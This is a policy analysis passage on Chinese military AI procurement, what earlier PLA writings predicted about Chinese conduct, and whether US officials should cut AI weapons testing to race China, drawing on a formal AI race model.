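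The purchasing records contain less evidence about ground robots. Some units asked for robot dogs for observation and surveillance, and CSET's researchers have also seen notices for dogs made by the Chinese company Unitree. *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) traces Unitree's most successful designs to innovations that the US military helped to fund. A request for a surveillance dog doesn't show that any unit has an armed one. But if a unit mounted a rifle on a dog it had bought for patrols, it would have a weapon that nobody had tested as a weapon, and the purchasing notice wouldn't show it.

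Some AI-related equipment seems to be in regular use. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul report that China has already placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space to monitor undersea activity and eventually track American submarines, and that officers and soldiers train with AI systems that simulate battlefields. A cautious military would start with uses like these, which don't involve firing at anyone, but it would also be more willing to let outsiders learn about them than about AI weapons.

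### Language models on military networks

Chinese military units quickly began asking for commercial language models. In March 2025, about two months after DeepSeek's R1 model made the Chinese company world-famous, a unit in Anhui Province issued a notice asking for DeepSeek to be built into a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise attack and defence. McFaul and Bresnick describe this notice and several others in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. One, from August 2025, was for a system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another was for a DeepSeek-based system to command an "unmanned cluster".

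That last request is the closest of these to a weapon. The published description doesn't specify whether the language model would relay a commander's orders to the vehicles, plan their routes or assign them targets. These jobs would call for very different tests, because a hallucinated route might lose the PLA a drone, while a hallucinated target might get someone killed.

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China issued a joint report on Chinese AI models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) sets out the PLA notices that the committees found:

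- In October 2024, a notice called for models from the Chinese developer Zhipu on a military office network.
- In January 2026, the PLA wanted servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.
- In May, it invited comments on a project to run four families of models on an internal network with no internet access, partly to build agents, which are systems that carry out tasks.
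- In July, it asked for a model to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions, and for DeepSeek on a cyber range.

These are all requests, and the committees did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, had gone further in a letter about chip exports, calling DeepSeek "now integrated" into PLA systems. Some integration is likely. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported that dozens of procurement documents over six months specified DeepSeek-based tools, and that defence companies had won contracts to develop AI tools for the PLA. Reuters journalists saw a dozen such tenders but could not verify all of Jamestown's, according to *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs*. Recorded Future (2025) also describes patent applications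 for using generative AI to process satellite imagery and write intelligence products, though a patented system may never reach a unit.

The May project's one firm condition is that the models must work without the internet. The PLA can plainly set strict requirements for commercial AI when it worries about secrecy. The conditions IANS reports cover which models are used and where they run, and none limits how often the models may be wrong. The full notices could contain such limits, and a buyer might reasonably wait to set them until it has tried the models.

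The House Homeland Security Committee warns in its report that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee is concerned about American companies, but PLA testers who download the same models face much the same problem, though they may get more help from the developers. The committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

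### The commander in the newspaper and in the notices

Lim sees a divergence between what the PLA buys and what it says internally. PLA Daily insists that commanders decide, but the leadership has removed many of the most experienced commanders and is investing heavily in software to help commanders make decisions.

Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul attribute the purchases to Chinese leaders' distrust of the chain of command, which they fear could not keep up with a fast-moving war. Decision-support software could help by anticipating what an enemy will do. The US military requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" by well-trained personnel, but the three warn that the PLA may be tempted to use the software as a substitute for its weak officer corps.

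The notices support only part of this argument. They show that the PLA wants decision support, but none of the requests quoted in the CSET study gives weak officers as the reason. The study also points out that armies with experienced officers buy similar software. The case that weak officers are the motive rests on other, fairly strong evidence of the leadership's distrust. It would be circular to use that distrust to explain the purchases and then cite the purchases as proof of it.

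On paper, the notices are also closer to PLA Daily's position than Lim suggests. Most of the requested systems would gather information, make forecasts or propose plans, which is the role PLA Daily assigns to AI. A 2017 Chinese government plan likewise encouraged using AI as "a strong support to command and decision-making". Even the PLA writers who expect machines to take over more decisions think this kind of help will come first. In the first phase of their forecast, according to an NDU Press article (2025), a commander planning a mission might ask a language model trained on ancient wars for similar cases.

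The gap is wider in practice because a commander can keep the final decision but have too little time to make it. If the system for controlling more than 80 airborne assets were directing 80 armed drones, and each found one target in the same minute, a single operator would have three-quarters of a second to judge each strike. Spreading the targets over ten minutes would allow seven and a half seconds. The PLA could add operators or have the commander approve a whole group of targets at once, and the aircraft may carry only cameras. But if they are armed, the promise that a human makes every final decision becomes harder to keep at this scale, even if PLA Daily never withdraws it.

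Weak officers make the problem worse because they catch fewer of the software's mistakes. Suppose decision support software produces ten bad plans in every 100. An experienced commander who catches eight of them lets two through, while an inexperienced one who catches only three lets seven through. To get that back down to two, the software could produce only about three bad plans in every 100. So if the PLA is buying the software because its officers are weak, it needs a stricter standard for the software than an army with good officers would.

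## Whether earlier Chinese military writing predicted what followed

Outsiders may not learn for years how strictly the PLA tested its AI weapons, but they already know what happened after many older Chinese military texts appeared. In the four cases below, people inside the Chinese system published complaints about the PLA or arguments for restraint. Foreign analysts used some of these texts to forecast what China would do, and could have used the others.

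### Complaints about training and command

PLA Daily first published the "Two Incompatibles", the complaint that the PLA was not up to its tasks, in an editorial on 1 January 2006, according to Blasko. Chinese sources attribute the phrase to Hu Jintao, who then chaired the CMC. Blasko (2008), in *The Pentagon-PLA Disconnect*, counted more than 20 uses by mid-2008, nearly all in Chinese.

The PLA tried to correct its faults, but slowly. Its major reorganization began in 2015, nine years after the editorial and under a different leader, and created five joint theatre commands in 2016. The "Five Incapables", a complaint about officers who could not carry out basic tasks of command, brought a quicker response. PLA Daily was using the slogan by October 2015, and the army said its 17 long-distance exercises in 2016 were meant to fix the problem. In January 2018 the PLA issued a new training outline,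 citing the related complaint that its officers could not command a modern war. That summer all four services held sessions on the Five Incapables for senior officers.

It is harder to show that any of this worked. In December 2018, after three years of reform, PLA Daily reported that Xi still considered the PLA's inability to fight and command a modern war a prominent problem. Blasko and Gunnell, in their chapter in Frohman and Rausch, found that the Five Incapables still appeared in the newspaper several times in 2023. Herczegh, in *China's Military Self-Critique*, describes another long PLA Daily article that criticized "profound deficiencies" in joint operations. Foreign specialists disagree on how much the PLA has improved. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, describes a wide range of opinion on whether it can carry out modern operations at all.

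The complaint that the PLA had too few helicopters is specific enough to trace. After the Sichuan earthquake of May 2008, the PLA sent about 100 helicopters, nearly a quarter of the army's fleet, and People's Daily commented that there were still too few. By 2018 the PLA had a new helicopter, the Z-20, but in July of that year a member of the army's staff wrote, borrowing the language of the Two Incompatibles, that the army's air assault force was still too small for its missions. The army may have bought helicopters too slowly, or its missions may have grown faster than its fleet.

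The complaints don't seem to have delayed new weapons. Jiang Zemin, who chaired the CMC before Hu, had laid down a principle that could have done so. He said the PLA should train people first, because it was better for trained people to wait for equipment than for equipment to wait for them. But Blasko found that units sometimes received new equipment unexpectedly and had nobody who could operate it. The first brigade to receive the DF-26, a missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, had its soldiers in place before the missiles arrived, but they had no manuals and had to write their own teaching material. In none of Blasko's many examples did the PLA hold a weapon back because its troops were not ready.

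The Chinese military's self-criticism may be a better guide to when China will fight than to which weapons it will field. Blasko concluded from it in 2019 that senior leaders had little or no appetite for real combat, and China has stayed out of major wars since. But China had already stayed out of major wars for decades, so an analyst could have predicted continued peace with little evidence from PLA Daily.

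The warnings about AI resemble this case more than any other, because the people who wrote them mostly want better weapons, not fewer. If the pattern repeats, we should expect the PLA to add courses, datasets and test ranges, probably over a decade or more, while it continues to field new systems. However, CMC chairmen backed the old slogans, and an engineer's paper on adversarial samples has no such backing. The old complaints were also mostly about officers, so they do not show whether a complaint about a defective weapon would delay that weapon. A fix that takes ten years is also much less useful for AI, because the software may have changed completely by then.

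### A small nuclear arsenal

For decades, Chinese officials and strategists wrote that China needed only a small nuclear arsenal that could survive an attack and strike back. The 2006 defence white paper called for a "lean and effective" force. For most of this period, such texts were a better guide to what followed than American intelligence was. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reviews most of the American forecasts in the table below, and *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes the Pentagon on its 2020 forecast. The 2015 forecast is from *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel, 2015).

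| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1984 | More than 800 warheads by 1994 | Roughly 200 to 300 |
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, 1999 | More than 460 by 2020 | Low 200s |
| Cunningham and Fravel, 2015 | Modest expansion | About 620 in 2026 |
| Pentagon, 2020 | Double the low 200s within a decade | More than 400 by 2022 |
| Pentagon, 2021 | 700 by 2027 and up to 1,000 by 2030 | Low 600s through 2024 |
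| Pentagon, 2022 | About 1,500 by 2035 | Reports since 2023 have omitted the figure |

The recent totals are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues get a total above 600 only by assigning up to 160 warheads to new missile silos. Still, the arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020, which is more than a modest increase.

Cunningham and Fravel read Chinese military doctrine and more than 60 articles from a journal of the Academy of Military Science, and they interviewed military and civilian experts in China. They could not interview anyone who planned or operated the nuclear missile force. According to a summary from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, they concluded that China was "unlikely to dramatically increase" its relatively small force. In 2020 and 2021 the PLA began building three fields of about 100 missile silos each.

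The Chinese experts seem to have been as surprised as the foreigners. Tong Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) found that shortly before foreign scholars revealed the silos, senior experts, some of them in the military, were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible. In private, many still did not understand the military reason for the build-up. If Zhao is right, these experts knew the subject well and believed what they wrote, rather than lying to foreigners or asking for money, but they were wrong about their own country.

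They missed a change in the top leader's views. Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, describes those views as the most important influence on China's nuclear forces since 1964. In 2015 Cunningham and Fravel had also based their forecast on the top leader's views, which seemed stable partly because Xi had used much the same language as earlier leaders when he spoke to the missile force in December 2012. But a new leader who planned to change the policy could have said the same thing.

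Zhao reports that Xi later removed earlier leaders' limits on the military's nuclear plans and that civilian experts lost access to the discussion. Nuclear scientists and missile engineers, who tended to favour restraint, had already been losing influence for years. The missile force probably gained influence when it became a full service, the Rocket Force, at the end of 2015.

Before that, restraint had left China at real risk. Cunningham cites a Chinese scholar's estimate that in 2010 China had only a 38 per cent chance of successfully retaliating against the continental United States from its everyday level of alert. China could have afforded more nuclear missiles, since it was quickly building conventional ones. It also chose not to expand its nuclear arsenal much after the United States announced its plan for missile defences in 1983, or after it left the treaty limiting such defences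 in 2002. China's government probably meant what it said, since it accepted so much risk for so long, but its successors may not agree.

The official wording stayed the same despite the change. A textbook that the PLA's National Defense University published in 2020 still called for a "lean and effective" force. In December 2025, BOL News' *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields, says Pentagon* carried a statement from the Chinese embassy in Washington that China kept its nuclear forces at the "minimum level" its security required. Neither phrase includes a number, so China could triple its arsenal without withdrawing either. The promise of "human control" over AI weapons is just as loosely defined.

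Other parts of the 2015 forecast have held up better. Cunningham and Fravel also expected China to keep its policy of never using nuclear weapons first, and officially it still does. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* argues that the build-up strengthens China's ability to retaliate and does not contradict that policy. Chinese writing also gave some hint of growth. *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma* (Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, 2023) examined Chinese debates about a worsening security environment. Cunningham agrees that Chinese experts had grown steadily more worried about American weapons, but not worried enough to explain an expansion on this scale. Someone who read them closely might have predicted a larger arsenal, but probably not three silo fields.

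The Chinese leadership has been most consistent about control over weapons. It traditionally kept most nuclear warheads in a central depot, away from the missiles, even though this made the force easier to destroy. Two top bodies, the Politburo Standing Committee and the CMC, must agree before anyone can launch. This suggests that the party will give up some military effectiveness to keep a weapon from firing without orders. But leaders will probably give up much less for control over drones, because a stray drone, unlike a stray nuclear missile, probably could not destroy the regime.

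### Launching on warning

A country with a launch-on-warning posture fires its missiles once it detects an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. This resembles the problem of AI weapons because people must act within minutes on information from machines.

*The Science of Military Strategy*, in the edition published by the Academy of Military Science in 2013, favoured launch on warning. It argued that the policy would save Chinese missiles from destruction and was compatible with never using nuclear weapons first. Several of the experts whom Cunningham and Fravel interviewed in Beijing in 2014 disagreed. Some thought launch on warning would break the no-first-use promise, and one said that the book's passage on it was not widely accepted. Another thought China would not adopt it because the arsenal was too small to use this way and China could not tell whether an incoming missile was nuclear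 until it struck.

About 12 years later, the book looks like the better guide. Erickson (2025) lists the main findings of the Pentagon's December 2025 report, which describes an "early-warning counterstrike" posture. According to the report, China can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and issue an alert within three to four minutes, and it has loaded more than 100 silos.

The outcome is less certain than this suggests. In 2023 Cunningham thought the evidence was also consistent with China assembling the equipment but not yet having decided to use it. Kristensen and colleagues think that China still stores nearly all its warheads apart from its launchers, so few of its missiles would be ready for a quick counterstrike. They also caution that American government statements about China's forces rarely come with evidence and can reflect worst-case thinking.

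If the Pentagon is right, the practical objections did not last. A bigger arsenal addressed the worry about numbers, and better sensors gave commanders more time, though detecting a missile doesn't reveal what it carries. Many Chinese warnings about AI are also objections to the current technology, such as scarce data or links that an enemy can jam. An engineer who opposes fielding a drone for those reasons may support it once the data and links improve, and a hurried commander may decide that they have improved enough.

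The 2013 book also gives a reason to be wary of public disagreement among Chinese experts. As one way to strengthen deterrence, it recommends sometimes "allowing different people to speak with different voices". This shows that PLA strategists have seen a use for letting foreigners hear more than one Chinese opinion, but the advice concerns nuclear weapons, and nobody has shown that the authorities arranged the debate about AI in this way.

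### Weapons in space

In June 2002 China and Russia proposed in Geneva that states agree not to place weapons in orbit. On 11 January 2007 the PLA destroyed an old Chinese weather satellite with a ground-launched missile, leaving thousands of pieces of debris. Thirteen months later, China and Russia put forward a full draft treaty against weapons in space.

China did not strictly contradict its 2002 proposal, because the missile never entered orbit and the satellite was China's own. But a foreign official who had taken the proposal as a sign that China would not build anti-satellite weapons would have been proved wrong within five years. Such weapons take years to develop, so engineers were probably already working on this one while diplomats were arguing for the ban.

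China's restraint over nuclear weapons may even have depended on weapons like this one. Cunningham argues that after the Cold War, China relied on counterspace weapons, precise conventional missiles and cyberattacks to pressure an enemy without having to threaten to use nuclear weapons first. A country can therefore show restraint with one weapon while building up another.

China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons has the same weakness as its proposals on space. It is so narrow that the PLA could still field many dangerous drones. The comparison applies only to what China tells other governments, since the space proposals were diplomacy, not technical warnings for a Chinese audience.

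### When the writing was a good guide

Four cases are too few to show how often Chinese military writing predicts conduct. Even if they were a random sample and the writing had been right in two of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent. They are also not a random sample, because the nuclear build-up is famous for having surprised people, and few researchers look for Chinese texts that correctly predicted unremarkable events.

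The score also depends on how we count. Year by year, the writing in favour of a small arsenal was right about 30 times before it was wrong. An analyst who had read none of it would have done just as well by predicting each year that the arsenal would stay about the same size. The writing's correct predictions for 1983 and 2002 count for more, because China had a reason to expand in those years and did not.

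An author's high rank didn't reliably predict what the PLA would do. CMC chairmen endorsed both the lean arsenal and the principle of training people before equipment arrived, but the arsenal eventually grew too large to be called lean in any ordinary sense, and the PLA often didn't train people first. High rank makes it more likely that a text describes current policy, but not that the policy will last. Rank was more useful when Chinese sources disagreed. On launch on warning, for example, the Academy of Military Science's book seems to have been a better guide than the experts in Beijing.

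A better sign was how much China had to give up to follow its stated position. It accepted a weak deterrent for decades, and its conduct matched its writing throughout. Opposing weapons in orbit required little sacrifice, and foreigners could learn almost nothing from that opposition about the missile China was developing on the ground. Most Chinese warnings about AI have so far also involved little sacrifice, since outsiders know of no weapon that the PLA wanted but held back because of them. If they learned of one, the warnings would start to look more like the old nuclear restraint.

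Whether China acted on earlier military writing depended mostly on its leader's aims. China's conduct matched arguments for a small nuclear arsenal while its leaders agreed with them, but not after Xi wanted a larger one. The Two Incompatibles, a criticism of the PLA's ability to fight a modern war, had been in print for nine years before Xi began his major reorganization of the force. Xi's aims for AI are already known, and they make the PLA more likely to act on warnings about jamming or poor data than on warnings about harm to civilians.

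A wrong forecast about AI would probably take longer to discover than the wrong forecast about nuclear weapons did, because satellite images showed the new silos while the PLA was still building them.

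## What follows for arguments about racing

Other governments have to decide how thoroughly to test their own AI weapons long before they can learn how thoroughly the PLA tested its weapons. In the United States, one argument for haste runs as follows:

1. China will field AI weapons after less testing than the United States requires.
2. Fielding them early will give China a military advantage.
3. The United States can match that advantage only by testing less.
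4. The United States should therefore test less.

Two important American documents each contain part of this argument. The first is the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government. Its chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* comes close to the claim about Chinese testing. The commissioners saw "little evidence that U.S. competitors have equivalent rigorous procedures" for making sure that AI weapons are responsibly designed and lawfully used. They also expected little from treaties. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* quotes them as saying that commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones". In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, the commission's leaders, Schmidt and Work, wrote that America must win the AI competition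 with China and could not defend itself "without ubiquitous AI capabilities".

But the commissioners did not conclude that the United States should test less. They thought the Pentagon's existing procedures could produce safe and reliable weapons, and they wanted American officials to stress to China the need for rigorous testing.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026) comes closer to that conclusion. In this memorandum, the secretary wrote that military AI will be a race and "therefore speed wins". He told officials that being too slow is a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". (Alignment is roughly how well an AI system does what people want.) He also set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and asked for the newest commercial models to reach the troops within 30 days of public release.

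One sentence of the strategy deals directly with testing, telling officials to "eliminate blockers" to a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation and certification". The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", so the secretary probably saw testing as one of the things that inhibit fielding, though the sentence could also mean clearing away whatever slows the testers down. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the US Navy's own AI strategy repeats the trade-off between speed and alignment.

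The Pentagon memorandum never names China and contains no claim about how carefully any adversary tests. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the whole strategy as an attempt to act on a single premise, that the side that learns and fields fastest wins. Someone who accepts that premise has the same reason to hurry whether or not a rival is careful, and so can ignore Chinese warnings.

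### Will China test less?

If the warnings reflect real restraint, China is less likely to field poorly tested weapons, but it may still field weapons quickly. An army that demands 3,000 trials of a drone and can run 100 a day finishes in a month, while an army that demands only 300 but runs two a day takes five months. China has a large drone industry and could probably run many trials. American planners who learned that the PLA had strict testing standards would still need to know how fast it could test.

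If the warnings are instead meant for foreign diplomats or Chinese funding officials, American planners lose a reason to doubt that China will cut corners, without gaining evidence that it will. In the earlier example, the warnings raised the estimated chance of strict Chinese standards from 30 to 56 per cent. If they turn out to be uninformative, the estimate should return to 30 per cent. A lower estimate would require other evidence, such as falsified tests.

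The commission's judgment that there was "little evidence" has a similar limitation. China publishes so little about weapons testing that outsiders would have found little evidence of rigorous procedures whether or not it had them. The commission also wrote before China's 2022 testing regulation, which requires combat trials. Its judgment now looks out of date on whether China has procedures for testing whether its weapons work, but it has held up better on lawful use, since the published Chinese rules barely address that subject.

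### Does less testing bring an advantage?

Even if China does test less, it may not gain from it. If the Chinese authors who warn that untrustworthy systems fight badly are right, a PLA that skips tests of effectiveness will get worse weapons, and so will an American military that follows its example. The authors' motives matter little here, because a drone that fails under jamming will fail whether the engineer who pointed this out was concerned or seeking funding.

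Skipping tests of safety and control is different, because it could save time without making a weapon less deadly. Suppose full testing of the imaginary drone takes ten months, including three spent on how it behaves around civilians and whether an operator can stop it. An army that skips those three months of tests gets a drone sooner that destroys just as many tanks. The racing argument is most plausible for these tests, and Chinese technical warnings are least helpful here, since most of them concern reliability. Still, a three-month lead matters only if a war starts during it or if the army gains the same lead with every new model.

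Recent wars provide the best case for fielding early and correcting faults in use. Probasco and colleagues say that quick turnarounds encourage experimentation and can improve military capabilities in a short time, as they have in Ukraine. In a hypothetical year-long war, two armies can each launch 1,000 drones a month. The first fields its drone at once, hits with 40 per cent of them, and learns enough from combat to add ten percentage points a month until it reaches 80. The second tests for six months and then fields a drone that hits 80 per cent of the time. The first army scores 8,600 hits and the second 4,800.

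The result changes if the war starts six months later and lasts only six months. The careful army has finished testing by then and again scores 4,800 hits. The hasty army has had its drone in service all along, but if peacetime use taught it nothing, it starts at 40 per cent and scores 3,800. Ukraine is therefore a good guide for a country already at war, but a much worse one for the United States and China while they are at peace with each other.

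Americans could reply that their forces do fight. The Pentagon memorandum lists operational data from two decades of combat among the country's advantages, and no other military can copy it. Such data helps, although a drone that learned to find targets in the Middle East may do badly over the Taiwan Strait. Some faults also need to be fixed before a system is used. A unit can lose a few cheap drones and report the problem the same evening, but software that mistakes an exercise for an attack may start a war before anyone can fix it.

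### Other ways to keep up

The racing argument also assumes that testing is the main cause of delay in fielding weapons. The secretary's own list of obstacles includes data sharing, security approvals for software, contracting and hiring. In a hypothetical 36-month programme, contracts and approvals take 12 months, development takes 18 and testing takes six. Halving the time for contracts and approvals would save six months, as much as abolishing the tests. The strategy also includes a project called Ender's Foundry to speed up simulation, which could let testers do more in the same time.

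Probasco and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the PLA's short procurement deadlines. They recommend that American leaders reform acquisition, pay for a diverse research portfolio and make room for rapid experimentation and "responsible AI adoption". They also point out that the Pentagon and NATO have an advantage unrelated to testing, because both have offices that seek out start-ups while the PLA shuts young firms out of many of its tenders. Another of their recommendations is to invest in ways to hide from or deceive Chinese sensors. The United States would then have less need to match every Chinese drone.

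Reform could make testing more vulnerable to cuts, though. If contracts take six months instead of 12, testing makes up a larger share of the total time, and impatient officials will notice. Some deadlines would also limit testing directly. If a new model has to reach the troops within 30 days, testers can complete 3,000 trials only by running 100 a day. That pace is feasible for software that summarizes documents, but hardly for live flights in haze and under jamming.

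### When the reading of Chinese texts changes the choice

A hypothetical American official must either test a new drone fully or cut the tests short, without knowing whether China's standards are strict or loose. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for the outcomes for the United States, under three assumptions about what haste achieves.

| Effect of cutting tests | Test fully, strict China | Cut tests, strict China | Test fully, loose China | Cut tests, loose China |
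|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a hasty rival an edge unless others match it | 80 | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Produces weapons that fight badly | 80 | 70 | 75 | 60 |
| Pays off at once, because a war has started | 55 | 65 | 40 | 60 |

Under the first assumption, full testing is the better choice only if the official puts the chance of strict Chinese standards above 50 per cent. At 30 per cent, full testing scores 59 on average (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 50) and cutting tests scores 63, so the official should cut. If the Chinese warnings raise the chance to 56 per cent, full testing scores slightly higher, 67 to 66. If they raise it only to 39 per cent, because a lax PLA would often publish such warnings too, the official should still cut.

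Under the other two assumptions, the best choice is the same whatever one thinks of Chinese texts. If hasty weapons fight badly, full testing scores higher against either kind of rival, while in the wartime example cutting tests scores higher against both. Two American officials who disagree about testing may therefore interpret PLA Daily the same way and differ only over how well a half-tested drone would fight.

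Even where the reading of China's warnings affects the decision, it makes only a modest difference. With a 30 per cent chance of strict standards, an official who could find out China's real standard before choosing would score 66 on average, only three points more than one who always cut tests. Intelligence from inside a Chinese acceptance board would be useful, but better evidence on how half-tested drones perform in combat might be more useful.

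China's standard is fixed in the table, but the PLA might loosen its tests if it saw the Americans loosening theirs. Suppose the chance of loose Chinese testing is 70 per cent if the United States cuts tests and 45 per cent if it visibly tests in full. Under the first assumption, full testing would score 66.5 and cutting tests 63. The official should then test fully, even with the same low opinion of Chinese standards that favoured cutting tests before.

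### Is it safe to slow down?

The warnings could also support the opposite argument, that Chinese experts distrust AI weapons, so the PLA will field them slowly and other countries can take their time. This requires at least as large a leap as the argument for racing. It holds only if the warnings reflect real restraint, the people who share that restraint have power over fielding, and strict standards would slow fielding down.

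If the United States postpones a programme in 2026, it may have a gap in 2030, and Chinese restraint could disappear before then. The 2015 forecast that China's nuclear arsenal would grow only modestly proved wrong within about six years. An American planner who relied on a similar forecast about drones would have little time to recover if it proved wrong too.

The choice also depends on how bad a mistake would be. In the first row of the table, testing fully against a loose China scores ten points lower for the United States than cutting tests. A planner who thinks Taiwan could lose its independence as a result might score that outcome at 20 instead of 50. Full testing would then be the better choice only if the chance of strict Chinese standards exceeded 80 per cent. The most favourable estimate above is only 56 per cent, so a planner with this fear could accept that the warnings are probably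 sincere and still want to hurry.

Fear of accidents can be just as decisive in favor of full testing. If cutting tests might start an unintended war, an official could take 15 points off both scores for cutting tests in the first row. Those scores would fall to 55 and 45, and full testing would be better even if China were certain to have loose standards.

People who want full testing don't have to show that China is cautious. The 2021 commissioners thought their competitors were probably less rigorous and still wanted American weapons tested properly. The United States also wouldn't have to slow down to test fully, since it could pay for more test ranges or start testing earlier in development.

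### Why knowing more can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and finds that knowing more about each other can make them less safe. With some care, the same reasoning can be applied to countries racing to build AI weapons.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking fewer precautions makes a team faster. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

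Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and one leads by 0.3. If the leader takes full precautions, the other team can overtake it by taking far fewer. To prevent this, the leader reduces its own safety until the other team no longer gains by trying, which happens when safety equals the lead divided by the enmity. Because both teams can see how close the race is, a smaller lead makes disaster more likely. With an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. If the lead were 0.9, the leader could keep its safety at 0.9, and the risk would be 10 per cent.

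Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, can't react this way. The next table shows the risk of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*μ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

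In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. When capability varies more, as in the second row, skimping on safety is less likely to decide the race, so the risk falls. In the last row, where there is less enmity, two teams that know each other's capabilities can be safer than two that know only their own, which is an exception to the general pattern.

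This model covers information about capability, but not the case where a team learns its rival's safety level from the rival's journals. Chinese warnings contain both kinds of information, with complaints about poor sensors (what the PLA can build) and missing test standards (how carefully it builds). The model therefore supports only a limited conclusion about such texts. An accurate report that the PLA is close behind could lead the Pentagon to cut tests, and one that it is far behind could have the opposite effect.

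Learning that a rival is careful may not calm a race either. Suppose two teams are equally capable, enmity is 1, and one learns that the other has fixed its safety at 0.9. It can win by choosing 0.89, which adds almost no risk. The other team would then want to go below 0.89. So in a race with a single prize, the Pentagon might be tempted to cut tests a little and win if it discovered that Chinese restraint was real.

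The commissioners were more hopeful about nuclear weapons. They argued that states would have less incentive to build risky command systems if they were confident that others were not building them, and that promises could help even if no one could verify them. They called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, but in a true prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating even when it trusts the other, so confidence alone would not help. Their argument works if no state wants a machine that can launch nuclear missiles and each would build one only out of fear of the others.

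Most AI weapons probably fall between these cases. An army that fields drones early gains something, but a rival can catch up two years later, so there is no single prize. A bad drone also does most of its damage to its owner and to people nearby, whereas the disaster in the model ruins everyone. For both reasons, the model probably overestimates the danger from ordinary drones. Its gloomier results apply somewhat better to software that might misread a crisis between nuclear powers, because both countries would suffer from the mistake.

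### The same argument in Beijing

Chinese military writers can make the racing argument by presenting the United States as the country in a hurry. On 23 April 2026, PLA Daily published a commentary on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran. *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military* (Liu, 2026) reports that the commentary described the campaign as the first in which AI played a part in the entire cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence and identifying targets to planning and assessing the results. The commentary called this a "turning point", argued that the war had demonstrated the value of military AI, and urged the PLA to adopt the technology faster.

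In March, the defence ministry's spokesman criticized the United States for its reported use of AI in the war, presenting it as a danger. In April, the military's newspaper treated the same American practice as an example to learn from. It called for autonomous homing munitions that would keep working under electronic interference, swarms that could form up and attack together, software that would generate and compare several battle plans, and ways to disrupt an enemy's AI. In the passage on swarms, it told the PLA to keep to the principle of a human in the loop.

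The commentary has the same gap as the American argument. It offers the campaign as proof that AI is useful in war, but an army that had tested its software for years could have fought the same way. Nothing in Liu's account suggests that the Americans gained anything by testing less.

A Chinese officer arguing that the United States will cut corners also has better documents to cite than an American arguing the same about China. In the Pentagon strategy, a signed instruction comparable in authority to a CMC order, the head of the department tells officials to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. The public Chinese record contains calls to hurry but no known order that states the trade-off so bluntly. The officer could easily read too much into the strategy, since American legal requirements still apply and much of it concerns office software and data. But American analysts make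 a similar mistake, with much weaker evidence, when they treat Zhang Xicheng's commentary about racing for the buzzer as evidence of Chinese testing standards.

If each military treats the other's haste as a reason for its own, both could end up testing less than either would have chosen alone, and each could support its case by quoting the other accurately. The Pentagon could make this less likely by publishing more about the tests its AI weapons must pass, which would give Chinese officers who favour testing something to cite. Publishing the test results would be riskier, because they might show an enemy where the weapons are weak.

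### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rivals lower the risk by building trust and agreeing on common aims. Probasco and colleagues likewise recommend talks alongside faster acquisition. Their main concern is decision support systems, because commanders who rely too heavily on these systems may misjudge a crisis. They don't expect a binding agreement, but they think discussions could help establish norms and minimum technical standards.

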